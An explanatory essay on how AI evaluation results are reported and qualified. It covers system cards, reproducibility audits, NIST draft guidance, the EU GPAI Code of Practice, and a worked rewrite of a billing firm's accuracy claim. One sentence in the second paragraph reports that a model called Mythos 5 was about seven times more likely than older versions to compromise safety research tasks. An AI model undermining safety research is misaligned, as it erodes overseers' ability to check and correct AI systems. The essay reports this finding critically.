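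AI companies describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025. Google labelled its confidence intervals on one test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the reports on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 had no labelled intervals.

In 2026, researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. According to their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and the problem is industry-wide. They also criticised the card's wording because a reassuring headline appears above the finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to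 compromise safety research tasks.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 100,000 published results. At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. When several organisations reported the same metric for a model, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. A reader who doesn't know the settings can't tell whether such a difference comes from the model or the test.

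Some published qualifications are short and clear. In its system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI reports results on deliberately difficult conversations and adds that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". This helps keep readers from treating the error rates as a forecast. METR lists conclusions that its study of rejected patches doesn't support, for the same purpose.

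### What official texts ask for

NIST's draft guide AI 800-2 covers how evaluators should word their claims. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, a trade news report, the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors, qualifying claims and avoiding overgeneralisation. The draft also notes that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the task environment, although changing either can shift the results. Its companion, AI 800-3, helps evaluators name the estimand by distinguishing benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy.

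AI 800-2 is voluntary and apparently still a draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, comments were due by 31 March 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the draft in its own guidance, which doesn't cover how to interpret results.

A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), describes a four-stage method for designing the assessment. The method starts from an organisation's own objectives and produces a set of tests to match. The billing firm could start with "fewer customers have to write in twice" and then decide what to measure. Following this draft is also voluntary, and comments on it closed on 6 October.

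The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Developers who sign it promise that their evaluations of severe risks will have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means the results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. The test must also match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model equivalent software and tools.

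The Code also lets a developer avoid some duties, including outside evaluation, if a new model is at least as safe as an existing one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on tests of risky capabilities, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error. Without that allowance, a small test would favour the developer, because its wide confidence interval can make a real increase in risk look like chance.

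The two NIST drafts and the Code are not binding law, and none of them requires the billing firm to word its claim in a particular way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which places binding but vague duties on developers of the most advanced models.

### Two meanings of "confidence"

"Confidence" in "95% confidence interval" means how often a statistical procedure succeeds if its assumptions hold, whereas in "we have high confidence that the assistant is ready" it means someone's judgement after weighing all the evidence, including evidence about those assumptions. Intelligence agencies and the UN's climate panel use "high confidence" in the second sense.

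Statistical confidence and an assessor's confidence can differ widely. If the firm tested the assistant on 10,000 questions written by staff, the result would have a very narrow 95% interval, but an assessor who had never seen a customer's question should have little confidence in the result as a forecast of how the assistant will handle customers' questions. An experienced clerk could have high confidence that the assistant will do worse on disputes than on routine questions without calculating anything.

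Kalra and Paddock's calculation for driverless cars shows how easily a reader could mistake the first meaning for the second. If a fleet drove the required 275 million miles without a death, a newspaper might report that experts were 95% confident the cars were at least as safe as human drivers.

The 95% means only that cars with the human death rate would get that far without a death about 5% of the time. An assessor who suspected the cars had driven on easier roads could be much less than 95% sure that they were as safe as people. An assessor who knew they had far fewer injury crashes could be more confident.

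The simplest precaution is to use "confidence" only for the statistical level and to choose different words for judgements. For example, the manager could write "we think there is about a 70% chance that customers' questions resemble the test's, because a clerk compared 50 of each". AI evaluators have another reason to be careful with the word, since they also use it for a system's own estimate of whether its answer is correct.

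### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose the manager's first draft reads:

> We are 95% confident that the assistant answers 85% of our customers' billing questions correctly.

This takes a result for staff-written questions and applies it to customers. It also attaches the 95% to a single figure instead of a range, and most readers would take it as the manager's own degree of belief. A first revision names the right estimand and gives the interval with its assumptions:

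> We estimate that the assistant correctly answers 85% of billing questions like the 400 our staff wrote (95% confidence interval 81.5% to 88.5%). In calculating the interval, we assumed that the questions are independent random draws and that the automatic grader marked the answers correctly.

The finance director can't do much with this, because it doesn't mention customers. The second revision reweights the result for the customers' mix of questions and lists the differences that nobody has tested:

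> About half of our customers' questions are disputes, based on 200 recent chats. With that mix, we estimate the assistant's accuracy at 77% (95% confidence interval 71.5% to 82.5%). This estimate depends on two assumptions we have not tested: that customers' questions are no harder than staff-written ones of the same type, and that supervisors would agree with the grader.

This interval includes the uncertainty from sorting only 200 chats. The third revision turns the estimate into a claim about a definite period, with a result that would overturn it:

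> We expect supervisors to accept at least 70% of the assistant's answers to customers between January and March. From our test, adjusted for the share of disputes, we estimate 77% (95% confidence interval 71.5% to 82.5%). This estimate assumes that customers' questions are no harder than staff-written ones of the same type and that supervisors agree with the grader. We have tested neither assumption. During the pilot, supervisors will mark 400 randomly chosen answers. If they accept 260 or fewer, we will withdraw this claim. If the model or our prices change, we will check again.

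The whole 95% interval lies below 70% if supervisors accept 260 of the 400 answers (65%), and above 70% if they accept 300 (75%). For any number in between, the interval may include 70%, in which case the test doesn't establish whether the true rate is above or below it. If the true rate is 77%, the firm has about an 84% chance of getting 300 or more accepted answers.

This evidence has to come from real use. *NIST AI 800-4* (Kahra, Steed and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for monitoring AI systems after release, including to confirm that they work as expected in real conditions and to detect drift.

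The firm also has to choose its limits before it sees the results. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for testing language models in high-stakes work, asks evaluators to set minimum scores in advance so that nobody can choose a limit to fit the results. The researchers didn't do this in their own trial and recorded the omission as a finding. They noted that if the minimum had been 0.80 on every measure, their system would have failed on two.

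### How much qualification does a decision need?

A finance director who receives the third version may read only "77%", or decide that the manager doesn't know and ignore the whole paragraph. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have rarely adopted documentation that requires new forms and checklists. The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, argues in a comment on NIST AI 800-2 (2026) that the draft should do more to acknowledge readers without technical training. Neither source measured how managers respond to qualified claims, but the objection is plausible. The Mythos 5 card also shows that a caveat can have little effect on the overall impression.

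The decision that a claim informs should determine how precise the claim needs to be and how much evidence it needs. Suppose each correct answer saves the firm $3 of a clerk's time and each wrong one costs $7 to fix. The assistant then breaks even at 70% accuracy, because 0.7 × $3 equals 0.3 × $7. If a wrong answer about a dispute costs $27, the break-even point for disputes is 90%, far above the 61% the assistant scored on them in the test.

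The threshold also depends on whether a person checks the answers. The Princeton group's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* gives the example of an agent with 90% accuracy, which may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. If a clerk reads every draft, a correct one might save only $2, but a wrong one might cost just $1 of the clerk's time. The break-even accuracy would then be 33%, provided the clerk catches the errors.

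Once the firm knows its threshold, it can work out how many answers supervisors need to check. If the true acceptance rate is 77%, an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval will lie above the threshold requires roughly:

| Threshold | Answers to check |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50 |
| 70% | 280 |
| 75% | 3,500 |

The threshold also shows which qualifications to keep. A small drop in accuracy on customers' disputes could change the decision, so the director needs to know that nobody has tested this. The choice between the Wald and Wilson intervals could not, so it can go in an appendix. A version for the director could be as short as this:

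> We recommend a pilot. We expect the assistant to reach the 70% accuracy we need, but we haven't tested it on real customers' disputes, where its accuracy could fall below 70%.

This is harder for a developer, whose readers have different thresholds. A developer can't know which caveats matter to a hospital and which to a billing firm, so it has to publish enough detail for each to judge. The NIST draft suggests evaluators consider reporting results for individual items as well as averages, which would let the billing firm calculate its own figure for disputes. Reuel and colleagues offer separate views of the same record for researchers and policy readers, so they can provide a shorter summary without deleting the evidence behind it.
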